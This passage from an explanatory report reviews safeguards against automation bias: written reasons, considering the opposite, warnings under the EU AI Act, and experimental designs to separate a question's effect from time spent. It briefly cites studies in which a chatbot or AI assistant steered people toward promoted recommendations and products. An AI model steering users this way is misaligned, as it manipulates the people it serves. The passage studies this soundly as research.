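Having to write reasons therefore did more than make students suspicious, since suspicious students would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. Students had to explain rejections as well as acceptances, so they could not save work by rejecting suggestions, as people in the emissions experiment could by accepting figures.

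Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion seems to have had little effect, so an extra click is apparently not enough to make people examine a suggestion. About 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, accepted all eight. Of those who could accept everything with a single choice, 32% did so. The share was 16% among students who had to give reasons, though the difference between them and the students who made separate decisions without reasons was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

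Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the time and effort this takes. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. Students who spend more time on a suggestion may catch more flaws even if they never state a reason.

Requiring a written reason can also reduce the effort a person saves by accepting a suggestion without evaluating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student needs 20 seconds to evaluate a suggestion and two seconds to click "accept". Skipping the evaluation saves her most of that time. If she must also write a reason, she has to spend some time on the suggestion anyway, and evaluating it gives her something to write. Skipping the evaluation then saves her less, unless she writes an empty reason.

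Many students gave empty reasons. The most common reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were vague remarks such as "worth adding". Other students relied on a general rule, for example that more evidence is always good. Some students correctly rejected every flawed suggestion, but their reason, "Not really necessary", doesn't show that they had found any flaw.

Students can reject a bad suggestion for the wrong reason, as some did with the made-up theory. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. Those 18 would presumably have been more willing to accept a false theory that supported their argument. A ward manager might similarly reject an unsafe plan because it costs too much, without noticing the danger, and then accept a cheaper plan that is just as unsafe.

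Giving reasons could also have made students feel more responsible for their decisions. But the activity was anonymous and ungraded, so they had less reason to fear criticism than people in the accountability experiments, who expected to justify their performance. The researchers did not ask how responsible students felt, and more careful reading explains the result just as well.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally get from a current model. If only one in ten were flawed and students behaved the same way, writing reasons would keep them from accepting about 2.4 flawed suggestions for every hundred they saw. Judging by the median times, each reason takes about 22 seconds, or 37 minutes for a hundred suggestions, which is roughly 15 minutes for each flawed suggestion avoided. A hospital might gladly spend that long to avoid a dangerous staffing plan,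 but few people would do so to avoid an awkward sentence.

### Considering the opposite

Some safeguards specify what people should think about. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, designed one to counter selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that support it. They asked car experts to estimate the value of a real used car after considering a high or a low price. Before estimating, some of the experts had to give reasons against that price. The price had less influence on their estimates than on the other experts'.

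The result fits the theory, because listing reasons against a high price should bring to mind the rust and worn tyres that the price had led people to overlook. But the question also gives people more time with the problem and hints that the price is wrong. It may also help them adjust away from the price. Prizes for accuracy moved people further from an anchor when they knew whether the right answer was higher or lower, and an expert who has just listed a car's faults knows that its price should come down.

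*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) came closer to separating the effect of what people think about from the effect of wanting to think well. People with strong views on the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters crime. People normally judge such research more favourably when it supports their own view. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not reduce this tendency, but it was reduced when they were told to ask whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

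If the people in that experiment had not been trying hard enough, telling them to be fair should have helped. They seem to have needed a specific question because they did not notice their own bias. But they were defending opinions they already held, while the ward manager may have no opinion about the weekend until she sees the program's plan.

Considering the opposite is also harder with a plan than with a price, because a price can only be too high or too low, while a plan can fail in many ways. If the manager has to name two reasons why the program's plan might fail, she may think of a nurse who arrives late and a shortage of pumps, and still forget about the surgical ward's busy Saturday. The question helps only if the relevant fact comes to mind. Neither prompt in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment asked people for reasons to reject a plan, so the weak results there do not count against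 this safeguard.

### Warning people about automation bias

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that they may rely on a machine too much. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act includes a similar requirement. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

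These duties do not apply yet because an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due in August 2027 and will now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

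Evidence on anchoring gives little reason to expect that warning people will help much. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring was no weaker in people who had been warned about it. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that a warning made people adjust further from starting values they had produced themselves, but not from values the experimenters gave them. A machine's plan is more like a value supplied by someone else.

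Warnings about automation have a mixed record too. In the life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses more than people who had only heard that it could. Everyone in the classroom experiment saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but this was clearly not enough, since the students who gave no reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Nobody worked without the note, so the experiment can't show whether it helped at all.

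The timing of a warning may matter more than its presence. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with the steering chatbot, warnings during the conversation helped, at least when people did not have to reply to them. Teaching some people about the chatbot's tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed its steered recommendations, though with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a warning at the right moment shows people when to be careful, which an early warning does not.

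People can recognise an influence without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who noticed that an AI assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. They also cite five studies of emotional manipulation in false information, with 7,286 participants. Learning about the tactic helped people identify it, but helped them tell true content from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

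Similarly, a ward manager who knows about automation bias knows that she may accept the program's plan too readily, but not whether this weekend's plan is bad or what is wrong with it. She could correct for the bias by rejecting more plans, but she would also reject good ones. And if she sees the same warning every Friday, she will probably stop noticing it. Computer security research has found that people get used to repeated warnings, although changing how a warning looks can slow this down.

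Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related legal criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the Act concentrates on companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause automation bias. They ask whether the law should require only awareness of the bias or regulate its risk directly. They also argue that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce, since an inspector can easily check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether an overseer had it in mind when she approved a plan.

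Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. This would let the standards change as the evidence does. If the standards required only a sentence in the manual, a company could comply without improving anyone's decisions.

### Separating a question from the time it takes

If people accept fewer wrong plans after a designer adds a question, that doesn't show the question itself helped, because a pause of the same length might have worked equally well. The table shows how an experimenter could test this.

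| Safeguard | What it should do | What else it could do | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the plan appears | Interrupt quick acceptance | Give people time to form their own judgment | The same wait after the plan appears |
| Written reason for each decision | Make people evaluate the plan | Add time and hint that some plans are bad | An equally long piece of writing that does not evaluate the plan |
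| Question about assumptions | Make people analyse the plan | Add information and send people back to the files | The same list of assumptions, with no question to answer |
| Reasons against the plan | Bring contrary facts to mind | Add time and hint that the plan is wrong | The same number of reasons for the plan |
| General warning | Make people aware of their bias | Make people suspicious of every plan | Acceptance of right plans as well as wrong ones |

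Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that writes something other than an evaluation. If that group rejected as many flawed suggestions as the students who gave reasons, the benefit would come from time or from spending longer with the text. If it rejected no more than the students who wrote nothing, the benefit would come from giving reasons.

Asking some people for reasons in favour of a plan would give an even clearer answer. Suppose the ward manager has to list two reasons why the program's plan will work, and a colleague has to list two reasons why it may not. Both spend the same time thinking about the plan. If people accept bad plans because they think too little, both tasks should help. If they accept them because they remember mostly facts that support the plan, listing reasons for it should make the manager more likely to accept a bad plan, and listing reasons against it should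 make her colleague less likely to.
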